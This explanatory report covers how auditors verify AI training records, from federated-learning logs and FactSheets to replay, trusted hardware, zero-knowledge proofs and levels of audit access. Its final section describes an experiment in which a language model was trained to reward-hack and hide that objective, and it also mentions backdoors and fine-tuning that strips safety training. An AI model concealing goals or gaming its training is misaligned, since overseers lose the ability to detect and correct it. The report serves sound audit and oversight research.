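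4. **Post-processing.** This step is optional. The aggregator may add noise to the finished model to protect privacy, or adjust it to make it fairer. It then logs the method and the resulting model.

Leaving aside the claims about test data, a project with n parties and K rounds produces 3 + 3n + K(3n + 1) claims if every party replies every time and the aggregator does some post-processing. With five parties and ten rounds, there are 178 claims, which a person could read in an afternoon. With 50 parties and 200 rounds, there are 30,353, which would be impractical to compare by eye.

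Some of these claims must be consistent with each other. The hash that a city logs after preprocessing should reappear in each of its training claims. If the city trains on different texts from the ones it prepared, it has to either log the new hash, in which case the software will detect the mismatch, or sign a claim that contains a false hash.

The paper should discuss the signature on the specification in more detail. In its algorithm, the Admin Service signs the specification with its own key. If a consulting firm is the owner and the aggregator's staff run the Admin Service, the firm could later argue that someone altered the specification before the service signed it. The owner can easily prevent this dispute by signing the specification before handing it over.

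### Why both ends log every message

If only the aggregator kept a log, it could replace a city's reply and record the replacement as the city's work. If the city also keeps a log, replacing the reply makes the hash in the aggregator's claim differ from the hash in the city's claim, and the software can detect the difference without any information about the model. The second log also protects honest participants. If the aggregator accuses a city of never replying in round 4, the city can point to its signed entry from that round.

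This idea is older than federated learning. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built *PeerReview*, a system for networks of computers that belong to different organisations. Each computer keeps a tamper-evident log of the messages it sends and receives, and any other computer can ask for the log and check whether the computer that kept it followed the rules. *PeerReview* is designed to expose faulty computers and to let correct ones defend themselves against any false accusation.

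Two conflicting logs prove that something is wrong, but they may not prove who is responsible. *CLARINET* (Robie and Yoon, 2025) shows this with two cases. In the first, an honest sender sends a signed message, and the receiver discards it and records an invented message with an invalid signature. In the second, a dishonest sender sends a message with an invalid signature but records a different, properly signed one. In both cases the sender's log contains a properly signed message and the receiver's log contains a different message with an invalid signature, so an auditor who sees only the logs cannot tell the cases apart.

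Robie and Yoon propose a witness who passes the message on and records it in transit. Since a witness can lie too, they add a reputation system. A participant that can't tell which of two others is at fault lowers its opinion of both slightly, and one that is certain lowers its opinion of the culprit a lot. In their simulations, honest participants could learn something useful about the others even when more than half the network was malicious. The cities' prototype already has something like a witness, because all messages pass through cloud services that also forward evidence to the ledger. This arrangement could settle disputes only if someone other than the aggregator and the parties ran those services.

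### What the four properties add

Baracaldo and colleagues want claims to be verifiable, undeniable, auditable and tamper-evident. The terms overlap, but a record can have some of these properties without the others. A signed statement in a city's filing cabinet is hard to deny once found, but the city could replace it without anyone noticing. An unsigned entry in a shared ledger can't be changed unnoticed, but whoever made it can deny doing so.

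Undeniability includes consent, so each party signs the specification before training. If a city later claims it never accepted Krum, the owner can produce the city's signature. Auditability means any third party can prove misconduct from the record, so the cities could replace their auditor halfway through without losing the evidence. Tamper-evidence makes it likely, but not certain, that tampering will be detected.

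Verifiability is the most demanding property because it covers both the soundness of the specification and the participants' compliance with it. The software checks compliance well but is much less useful for checking soundness, because the predicates mostly compare what happened with what the owner prescribed.

### Three predicates for the cities' classifier

The paper prints a sample of the prototype's log. To see how the checks work, suppose the remaining entries are in order and the owner wants answers to three questions.

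| Predicate | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did every party use the prescribed learning rate? | The specification sets 0.1, and all five parties logged 0.1 | Yes |
| Did every party receive the model that the aggregator sent in round 3? | The aggregator logged the hash a68b0e5989a, and all five parties logged the same hash | Yes |
| Did all parties' replies contribute equally? | The aggregator logged that it selected update number 4 in round 5 | No |

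The "no" follows from the choice of Krum. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum because a single malicious party can push an average of the replies anywhere. For each reply, the aggregator measures the squared distance to every other reply and adds up the n − f − 2 smallest, where f is the number of faulty parties to be tolerated. It keeps only the reply with the lowest total, so in round 5 four of the five cities had no influence on the new model. The guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so five cities can tolerate one faulty member, and the aggregator adds up the two smallest distances for each reply.

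The owner could require only that each city's reply is selected equally often over the whole training, which means exactly twice each in ten rounds. Even if the aggregator picked a city at random every time, the chance of this would be 10!/(2!⁵ × 5¹⁰), or about 1.2 per cent. If training stopped after seven rounds, it would be impossible. Krum, instead of picking at random, tends to drop replies that are unlike the others, which a coastal city is likely to send if its residents write mostly about flooding. Baracaldo and colleagues hope to detect this kind of exclusion with such a predicate, since a party with unusual data may be the only one that represents a particular group of people.

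Nobody broke a rule in this example. The cities trained as the owner told them to, and the aggregator ran the specified algorithm. The failed predicate showed that two of the owner's requirements conflict. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a way to use several replies per round, which would reduce the conflict. The owner, who also writes the predicates, could instead delete this one.

An auditor can also make checks that nobody programmed. The aggregator logged an accuracy of 0.43734 after round 2 and reported having 391 test texts. These two claims are consistent, because 171 correct answers out of 391 give an accuracy of 0.43734. A logged accuracy of 0.43800 would have been inconsistent, because no whole number of correct answers out of 391 gives that figure. Stopping early at 90 per cent accuracy would have required at least 352 correct answers.

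One row of the published table contains a mismatch, probably because someone copied in the wrong value. The evidence column gives the data handler, the code that loads and prepares a city's texts, as CivitasKerasDataHandler, but the log entry next to it is KrumFusionHandle, the name of the aggregator's fusion code without its last letter. In a real project, a predicate that compared the two names would return "no". That result would only flag the difference, so the auditor would have to ask someone whether a city ran the wrong program or the logging software filled in the wrong field.

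### The FactSheet

After training, the software puts the claims and the results of the predicates into a FactSheet for the auditor. The FactSheet begins with an overview, followed by a table of predicates. A green tick marks each verified claim, and the auditor can open its evidence. The FactSheet also shows how the model's accuracy changed from round to round.

In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) originally proposed that suppliers of AI services write a document about each service, describing its purpose, performance, safety and security, along with its lineage, meaning the history of its data, models and settings. They took the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states in writing that a product meets a standard, often based on its own tests. A supplier could add new test results to a FactSheet but not remove old ones, and would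 need to issue a new version if the service changed. They also foresaw that software might fill in most of the document and post it to a ledger.

Arnold and colleagues knew that suppliers might choose flattering tests, and argued against leaving the choice of measures to them. They hoped standards would be precise enough for customers to repeat the tests, which could make third-party testing unnecessary for most services. They expected outside certification only where the stakes were very high or the public sector was involved.

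The 2022 version handles self-reporting better, at least for the training. The contents come from several organisations that sign separately, so the owner cannot edit a city's claim to make the project look better. But an owner who leaves out an awkward predicate will still pass every check. *FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) uses a FactSheet to help score the trustworthiness of federated models automatically, and the FactSheet's completeness counts towards the score. This gives owners a reason to fill in the form, but a complete FactSheet can still contain false claims.

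### What each role needs to know

The owner and the auditor need different information, even about the same step. The owner mostly needs it early enough to write workable rules and stop a faulty run, while the auditor needs it in a form that nobody could have changed afterwards.

| Information | Project owner | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the model | Needs it to choose the model and the data | Needs it to see whether the predicates cover what matters |
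| Specification | Writes it | Needs the signed copy in the ledger, rather than one the owner sends later |
| Participants | Needs to know who they are and what they agreed to | Needs to know which public key belongs to which organisation |
| Format of the data | Needs to know how the parties store their data, to write preprocessing rules that work | Needs each party's logged preprocessing steps |
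| Settings and programs used | Needs the results of the predicates, if possible during training | Needs the signed claims behind the results |
| Models sent and received | Needs the finished model | Needs hashes from both ends, and perhaps the stored models if the hashes differ |
| Test results | Needs them to decide whether the model is good enough | Needs them together with the size and hash of the test data |
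| Parties' raw training data | Does not see them | Does not see them; gets a hash, a size and a statement of origin |

The last row assumes that the owner is not also a party, since a city that leads the project can read its own residents' letters. The test texts are another exception, because the aggregator held all 391 of them in the prototype. Real cities would need a legal basis for sharing test texts, or would have to write artificial ones.

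Even when a party keeps its raw data to itself, its updates can contain enough information for an attacker to infer some of that data, as Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues point out. The algorithm as printed puts the replies themselves into the claims. The prototype reduces the risk by logging hashes and keeping the models in encrypted storage, which also keeps the ledger small. But an auditor then needs permission to open the storage, and someone has to make sure that the files are still there.

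### Matching logs and false claims

When the aggregator and a city log the same hash, they agree about which model passed between them. But no other party can confirm the learning rate a city logs, because the training happened on the city's own computers. The city could have used 0.5 and signed a claim that it used 0.1, and every predicate about the learning rate would still pass.

Haeberlen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log can be in order, and only another station nearby or a satellite image would reveal the error. They also note that a faulty computer can escape detection if the only other computer that detected the fault conceals the evidence. In the cities' project, an aggregator and a city that wanted to replace a reply after the deadline could both log the same false hash.

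A participant can also follow the rules as written and still defeat their purpose. Haeberlen and colleagues observe that when a shared storage system lets members choose how much space to contribute, nobody can accuse a member who contributes nothing of breaking the rules. Likewise, if the specification sets no minimum number of training texts, a city could train on ten, log that number truthfully and pass every check.

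The framework is therefore much better at catching mistakes than lies. If an employee types 0.01 instead of 0.1, the city's software will log 0.01 and the predicate will fail. Such mistakes may well be more common than cheating among five city administrations that all want a working classifier. A cheater who knows which claims to falsify has a good chance of going undetected, unless a false claim contradicts somebody else's.

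There is no evidence on how often either kind of problem would go undetected. Baracaldo and colleagues built a prototype and published examples from it, but they did not measure what share of faults it detects or how much extra time and storage it needs. A useful test would be to plant known faults in some runs, such as a swapped dataset or a wrong setting, and count how many appear in the FactSheet. Haeberlen and colleagues measured the overhead of their own system in three applications. When the system had to detect every fault eventually, the number of extra messages grew with the square of the number of computers, which limited it to a few hundred computers. Five cities would be far below that limit, but the two systems differ too much for the figures to apply here.

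### Later record formats

Newer formats differ in how much participants are asked to record and what an auditor can do with it. The least demanding format describes the finished run. *Federated Learning RO-Crate Profile* (Chadwick, Freitas and Hernandez, 2025) does this by adapting RO-Crate, a standard way of packaging research files with machine-readable descriptions. Version 0.1 requires an entry for the training process, the software that ran it and the resulting model. It recommends including the configuration files and an entry for each training dataset, while performance figures are optional. The profile is mainly meant to show a recipient which configuration to use when repeating the work. It normally treats the whole training as one action, so an auditor gets no separate accounts from the aggregator and the parties to compare.

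*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a much more detailed ledger for training language models. After each training step, or at chosen points, the software records which documents the model has just trained on, how well it performs and a hash-like commitment to its new weights. An auditor can then make four checks:

1. The list of documents matches the dataset that the developer committed to at the start.
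2. The chain of hashes is unbroken.
3. The first and last models in the chain are the ones the developer says they are.
4. The recorded test results are consistent with the other entries.

This suits a company that trains alone better than the 2022 framework does, because it does not depend on a second participant's log. It has a similar weakness, though, because the ledger does not prove that any training step was correct, so a developer could list documents it never used.

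For projects that anyone may join, *AuditFL* (2026) replaces the closed group of known members with a public ledger. Participants put down deposits, which they can lose, and can earn rewards. The ledger holds only short commitments, while the model files stay in separate storage that the design assumes is reliable. If a file disappears from that storage, the auditor still has the model's hash, but nobody can examine the model.

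Google has gone furthest towards controlling what happens instead of recording it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that now trains models for the Android keyboard. It relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer in which even the operator is not supposed to be able to read the data or change the program. Before a phone uploads anything, it checks that the permitted training program is in a public log. It then encrypts its data so that only that program, running in a protected area, can get the key. Outside auditors can read the program without owning one of the phones. Baracaldo and colleagues had suggested such hardware as a way for participants to prove which code they ran.

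One drawback is that the training data leave the phone, although in encrypted form. Cities without a legal basis for sharing residents' texts would have to ask whether this counts as sharing. The hardware also has known security weaknesses, as Daly and colleagues acknowledge. The public log is less complete than the cities' specification in one respect, because engineers can load settings into the running program without these becoming public. An auditor can read the program to confirm that no such setting would weaken the privacy guarantee, but may not be able to find out what learning rate Google used.

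## How can an auditor tell whether the training record is true?

Signatures and hashes protect a claim from forgery and later changes, but they cannot show that it was true when the participant signed it. A city that logs a learning rate of 0.1 may have used 0.5.

The trained model is better evidence, because a learning rate of 0.5 leads to different weights from a rate of 0.1. Training is a long calculation, and anyone with the same starting weights, data, settings and random numbers should get almost the same result by repeating it. An auditor can repeat part of the calculation, rely on a special chip that certifies which program it ran, or ask the trainer for a mathematical proof. The trainer is whoever did the calculation, whether a party in a federation or a company that trains alone.

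### Replaying a sample

Repeating a whole training run to check its record would cost an auditor as much as the original run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this routinely would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

It is cheaper to check a sample. Developers of large models already save the model at regular intervals during training, and these saved models, or checkpoints, divide the run into segments. Replay then takes four steps:

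1. The trainer logs a hash of every checkpoint, along with the data and settings for each segment.
2. The auditor chooses some segments at random.
3. For each one, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment and trains it on the recorded data with the recorded settings.
4. The auditor compares the result with the checkpoint at the end of the segment.

The trainer has to finish step 1 before the auditor begins step 2, because a trainer who knew the sample in advance could train those segments honestly and invent the rest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an auditor who starts checking during training may reveal a pattern in which segments they choose, so the paper favors waiting until the trainer has submitted all the hashes.

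If a run has N segments, of which k are forged, and the auditor replays m, the chance of finding at least one forgery is

P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is close to 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ, because each forged segment escapes the sample with probability 1 − m/N. For a run of 1,000 segments, the chances are:

| Forged segments | Auditor replays 5% | Auditor replays 10% | Auditor replays 30% |
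|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Under the earlier rule that honesty is the better choice when p ≥ b/L, a 40 per cent chance of discovery deters a trainer who would lose, if caught, at least 2.5 times what they would gain from the forgery. If the trainer forges only one segment and the auditor samples 5 per cent of them, the chance of discovery is 5 per cent, so the loss would have to be at least 20 times the gain.

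Sampling is therefore good at catching a trainer who cut corners throughout, such as by skipping half the training, but poor at catching one who did something wrong once. Jin and colleagues expect a clever cheat to tamper in as few places as possible. They suggest that the auditor also choose segments based on its specific concerns. If it is worried that someone secretly added data, it can check the part of the model that takes in data, at every step.

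### A test for every segment

Choi and colleagues wanted a test that used little enough compute to run on every segment, so that the auditor could replay only the suspicious ones. They used the term proof-of-training-data for any procedure that lets a trainer convince an auditor which data produced a model. In their version, the trainer gives the auditor a transcript containing the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.

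Their test works because a model temporarily does unusually well on texts it has just trained on. They measured how much smaller the model's error was on a given text than on texts it had never seen. In GPT-2 and in Pythia models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters (weights), this advantage was largest at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the text, and then faded. If the texts that a trainer lists for segment 12 show no such peak at checkpoint 12, something is probably wrong.

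The same test gives a rough upper limit on how much of the listed data the trainer left out. The auditor ranks some unseen texts by how much the model's advantage on them grew during the segment, and notes the cutoff for the bottom tenth. If 4 per cent of the listed training texts fall below that cutoff, then at most about 4/10, or 40 per cent, of the listed texts can have been missing from the training.

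All this can add as little as 1.3 per cent to the computing that the original training needed. Forged records could pass early schemes based on checkpoints. Choi and colleagues responded by making the trainer commit to its random seed and data order in advance, and their methods caught every attack published by then. They still describe the methods as heuristics without a guarantee, and accept that they will usually miss a difference of only a few texts.

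The test is also much better at finding missing data than extra data, because a model that has memorised every text on the list may also have trained on a thousand others. When Houjun Liu and Pratyusha Sharma later compared methods for their own system, the memorisation test did not reliably detect added texts.

### When two computers disagree

An honest replay of the training does not give exactly the same result on every machine. Computers round their intermediate results, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different types of GPU, the chips that do most AI training, add numbers in different orders, and the differences grow over many steps.

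An auditor can allow for this by accepting small differences. Choi and colleagues use a measure from earlier work, which divides the distance between the replayed and the recorded weights by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖).

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵᵢ is the auditor's result. If the weights moved by 10 units and Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ are 0.2 apart, the error is 2 per cent. The auditor then has to decide how much error to accept, since a strict limit will sometimes lead them to accuse an honest trainer, and loosening it makes cheating easier to hide.

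Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to remove the differences between the trainer's and the auditor's results. Both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round after each intermediate step. The results then match except where a value is so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds up and the other rounds down. In these cases, the trainer logs which way it rounded and the auditor copies the choice. On three types of NVIDIA GPU, the trainer and auditor obtained exactly the same weights for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million.

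If repeating the training gives exactly the same weights, the trainer and auditor can compare short hashes instead of whole models. If their final hashes differ, they compare hashes from halfway through the run, then keep halving the section that contains the first mismatch. For 1,000 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough to find it, and a judge with a modest computer can re-run the part of training just before it. This also protects the trainer from a mistaken or corrupt auditor. But the auditor has to repeat the entire training first, so the method suits a serious dispute better than a routine audit.

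### Checking during the run

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the replay onto the trainer's own computers and runs it during training. After each update to the model, the software records hashes of the data and the training state, and a compact fingerprint of the weights. It makes the fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix with far fewer columns, so that changing only a few weights in one row almost always changes the result.

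The software then computes a random number from the record it has just written. If the number falls below a threshold, it repeats the update and compares the results. The trainer can't cheat only on unchecked updates, because it has to commit to the result of each update before the software computes the number. It also can't keep restarting the run until the checks miss its cheating, because the verifier registers each attempt and counts an abandoned one as a failure.

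In the experiments, the software repeated 1 per cent of updates. If repeating a forged update always exposes it, the probability that k forged updates all go undetected is 0.99ᵏ. This is 37 per cent for 100 forged updates and less than 1 per cent for 500.

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. At the largest size, their system made training take up to 19 per cent longer and use up to 11 per cent more memory. It almost always detected added, removed or substituted data when there was enough of it to corrupt a model, a threshold estimated from earlier research on such attacks. They also tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model while keeping its fingerprint the same, but every attempt they reported was detectable from the fingerprint.

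However, these tests spread the altered data evenly over the run. If a trainer packed the same data into 20 updates, each with a 1 per cent chance of being checked, it would escape detection 82 per cent of the time.

The auditor also has to trust a program that runs on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma scramble its code to make it hard for the trainer to alter or imitate, and they state that they assume the trainer will not succeed. That assumption seems reasonable for the public leaderboard of research models they built, but less so for a company with skilled engineers and billions at stake.

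The certificate can also reveal more than a city would like. It contains fingerprints of short stretches of the training data, which let people check whether a particular text was used. This helps them find out whether a developer trained on the exam questions. But if a city trained a model on residents' letters, anyone with a copy of a letter could find out whether it was used.

### Trusted hardware

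A trusted execution environment, the kind of protected area Google uses for its keyboard models, can provide stronger evidence of which program was loaded than scrambled code can. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it has loaded, and the auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's key. If all the training takes place inside protected chips, the auditor can check the record without anyone repeating the training.

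Protection used to slow AI work considerably, but newer chips have reduced the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same machine with protection on and off in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Protection slowed a finished language model by 1 to 3 per cent with a good configuration, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard configurations. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business. The figures are for answering queries, and training may well slow down more because GPUs that train together exchange a lot of data, which the protected chips have to encrypt.

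Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by training on ordinary GPUs and using a protected processor only for replay. Their method is meant for a customer who sends data to a cloud company so that the company can adapt a model the customer is not allowed to see. The company divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps, and sends the customer hashes of the values at the edges of each block. The customer later picks some blocks, and the protected processor recalculates them and reports whether the results match the hashes.

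Training took 11 to 28 per cent longer for a model with 14 billion parameters and 18 to 36 per cent longer for one with 8 billion. Checking each block took 21 to 122 seconds. Storage may be the bigger problem, since the larger model produced 179 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples.

All of this depends on the chip makers. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantees fail if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. A handful of companies make these chips, which would worry a government that wants to verify a rival's AI training, though perhaps not a German city.

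### Proofs instead of trust

A zero-knowledge proof of training requires no trust in a manufacturer. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to prove that one trained a model correctly on a particular dataset without revealing anything else about the model or the data. The trainer fixes the dataset beforehand by publishing a commitment, which works much like a hash.

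To make the proof, the trainer writes the calculation as a long list of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random questions about them. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, and every entry in the product of two matrices is a sum. A method called sumcheck can verify a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds of questions, so a sum with about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A trainer with a wrong total is extremely unlikely to answer every round consistently.

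Making these proofs is still very slow. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) timed VeriLoRA, which proves a limited form of further training in which the original weights stay fixed and only a small add-on changes. For a model with 7 billion parameters and an input of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), proving one training step took 253 seconds, about 11,100 times as long as the step itself. VeriLoRA's developers had reported a factor of about 1,000. With 13 billion parameters, a step took 327 seconds to prove. Checking the proof took 40 seconds for the smaller model and 47 for the larger. Even a short run of 1,000 steps on the 7-billion-parameter model would take about 70 hours to prove.

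Proving that someone trained a whole model from scratch is harder still. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to the length of training, its randomness and the dependence of each step on the one before. One system, Kaizen, needs about 15 minutes for each training step of a fairly small image network. Simpler kinds of model are more promising. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method that builds decision trees from tables of data.

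A valid proof establishes only that its equations hold. Most current systems first convert the model's decimal numbers to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU did. Xia and colleagues describe an attack on proofs about a model's answers, in which a company chooses a large model's weights so that the model does no more useful calculation than a much smaller one. The proof is still valid, but the customer isn't getting the large model it is paying for.

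*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves time by not proving the training steps. The trainer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them without revealing the weights. For texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. This method suits claims about how good a model is, but not claims about what it was trained on, since a city that used letters it had no right to use might still get an excellent score.

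For the largest models, there is only a plan so far. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving randomly chosen pieces of a training run. They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, mostly because the GPUs' calculations would have to be exactly repeatable. They expect a working demonstration to take about three years and list thirteen unsolved problems, so their estimate deserves much less weight than the measurements above.

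A particularly useful idea for auditors is to put a device on the cables between the trainer's computers. The device hashes the data that pass through, which gives the auditor a log that the trainer did not write. Without such a log, a company that trains alone could in principle invent a consistent record of a run that never took place.

| Method | What the auditor must hold | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Cost to the trainer | Cost to the auditor | Largest model tested (parameters) |
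|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled replay and memorisation tests (Choi and colleagues) | Data, code, settings and checkpoints | Nobody, but the trainer must trust the auditor with its secrets | Saving checkpoints and fixing random seeds | From 1.3% of the original computing | 1 billion |
| Full replay with logged rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Data, settings and the rounding log | Nobody; a judge can settle disputes | Training with extra digits and keeping the log | A second full training run | 117 million |
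| *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma) | The certificate, the starting state and the finished model | A scrambled program on the trainer's computer | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Reading the certificate | 2.02 billion |
| Replay in trusted hardware (Jin and colleagues) | Hashes from the run | The chip maker | 11–36% more time, plus storage | 21–122 seconds per block | 14 billion |
| Proof of each training step (VeriLoRA, timed by Xia and colleagues) | Commitments and proofs | The mathematics, and whoever wrote the equations | 253–327 seconds per step | 40–47 seconds per step | 13 billion, training only a small add-on |
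| Proof of the finished model's score (Liang and colleagues) | A commitment, a proof and its own test texts | The mathematics, and whoever wrote the equations | 41–131 seconds per test | Under half a second | 13 billion |

The overhead figures come from different models and machines, so the table is more useful for seeing what each method requires than for judging which is fastest.

### Replay without seeing the data

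In the cities' project, each city trains on roughly 700 short texts for one epoch per round, so an ordinary computer could probably replay the training in minutes. But the auditor would need the residents' letters to do this, and may not be allowed to see them.

An auditor with access to the stored replies can repeat the aggregator's work without the letters, by running Krum again for all ten rounds and checking whether it selects the same replies. The auditor needs the letters only to repeat the cities' own training.

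The auditor could replay this part at the city's offices. The city loads its archived texts, and the auditor checks their hash against the ledger. The auditor then reruns the training from the model that the aggregator sent in that round and compares the result with the city's logged reply. This works only if the city has kept an exact copy of its texts, the random numbers and the version of the software it used.

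Ten rounds in five cities make 50 pieces of local training. Suppose one city forged all ten of its pieces. An auditor who replays five of the 50 at random has a 69 per cent chance of catching the forgery, but one who replays a single round in each city is certain to catch it. A city that forged only one round would still escape the second check nine times out of ten. Since the auditor is already in each city and the calculation is short, it should replay all ten rounds there.

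The two sides still have to agree on which computer to use, because the city could tamper with its own machine and the auditor could use its own to copy the letters. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, which covers parties with much less reason to trust each other, proposes examining records on computers with no connection to the outside world. It also helps if both sides can read the program beforehand. Lawfare reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a check using code that the participants could inspect.

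Trusted hardware could replace the visit. The design by Jin and colleagues keeps the model secret from a customer who knows the data, whereas a federation needs to keep the data secret from an auditor who may know the model. The same approach should work, because a protected processor in the city's offices can read both the model and the data and report only whether they match. The city would have to buy a suitable machine, and somebody would have to adapt software written for one cloud company and its customer.

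A city could also send a proof with every reply, showing that it trained the right model on the texts it had hashed. The letters would stay where they are, and nobody would have to visit. The cities' classifier is tiny compared with the language models in the table, so the proving time might be acceptable, but an expert would first have to turn its training into equations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the trainer first proves that the model came from the committed data. An auditor can then ask for further facts about the data or the model, each with its own proof. For example, the auditor could learn how many texts have fewer than five words without reading any of them.

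None of these methods shows that the letters are real. A city that was short of examples could invent 300 of its 703 texts, hash them and train on them exactly as the specification says. Replay would succeed and a proof would be valid. To catch this, someone has to pick texts at random and ask for the original submissions. A random sample of ten would include at least one invented text more than 99 per cent of the time. The city's own audit office may be the best choice to do this if it is already allowed to read the letters.

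## How much of the model and the organisation must an auditor see?

An auditor could replay every round of the cities' training, check the residents' letters and find nothing wrong, and still not know whether the classifier makes more mistakes on letters in poor German, whether officials ever read the letters it can't classify, or who approved the launch after a disappointing test. The training record covers none of this, because it all happens after the last round or outside the training.

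The gaps are larger at a company that builds general-purpose models. A language model can go wrong in far more ways than a program that sorts letters by subject. Its developer may also use a version internally that the public never sees. The decision to release a model may be made in a meeting, and an auditor can't learn about that decision by examining the weights.

### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of access, using terms taken mostly from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and study its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while working on an input) and train it further. Grey-box access lies in between, and might include the probability the model gave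 to each possible next word. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and uses the model, such as code, training data and the results of internal tests.

It helps to split the last category in two, because a company can hand over documents without letting the auditor question the people who wrote them.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
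|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Does the model refuse these 500 requests for help with a cyberattack? | Would it refuse a request that nobody has tried? |
| Model internals | Does the model register whether a user is conservative or liberal? | Did the company test the model properly before release? |
| Training data and documents | Did the training data include the exam on which the company reports a high score? | Did staff follow the written release procedure? |
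| Staff and decision records | Who approved the release, and which test results had they seen? | How often does the model give false medical advice? |

The question about political views comes from Casper and colleagues, who were interested in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor who can query the model can collect examples of it pandering or not pandering. If the auditor can also read the activations and finds no sign of the user's politics there, this is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to those politics.

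Still, queries are the only item in the table that shows what the system does. For this reason, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access. A document can describe a safeguard that the company never switched on, but an auditor who sends a request it should block will see how the system responds.

### The argument against queries alone

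When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models worked mostly by querying the models and reading a few summary documents. Some companies were content with this. In 2021 Google had told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

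Their main objection is that a language model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. An auditor has to guess which ones matter, and can easily miss a backdoor, which makes the model behave differently when a particular trigger appears in the input. Queries can prove that a fault exists, but an auditor who finds none after any finite number of queries still hasn't shown that the model is free of faults.

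A model can pass every test query in an audit and still fail many times in use. If 1,000 random queries produce no failure, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, since a model that failed that often would pass all 1,000 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But at that rate, a service that answers a million queries a day could fail 3,000 times daily. The 0.3 per cent limit also holds only if the auditor's queries resemble those of real users, and they may not, because people who want to misuse a model choose their words carefully.

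An auditor who can only query a system also cannot tell which part of it produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief gets the model without the filter. An auditor who can train the model further can directly test what a thief could do with it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few harmful examples removed most of a model's safety training.

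A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying fault in place.

Much of the evidence for these points came from research on attacking models, especially image models. That research showed that people with access to a model's internals find weaknesses faster, but it did not compare whole audits with different levels of access.

### A model with a hidden objective

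Marks, Treutlein and colleagues came closer to such a comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an experiment at Anthropic. One team trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in training in ways the designers did not intend. Four other teams, who did not know the objective, then tried to find it.

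According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of the four teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send queries and failed despite extensive efforts.

Four teams are too few to rule out chance. If access made no difference and exactly one of four equally skilled teams failed, that team would be the query-only one a quarter of the time. The three successful teams also received both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from their success which of the two they needed.

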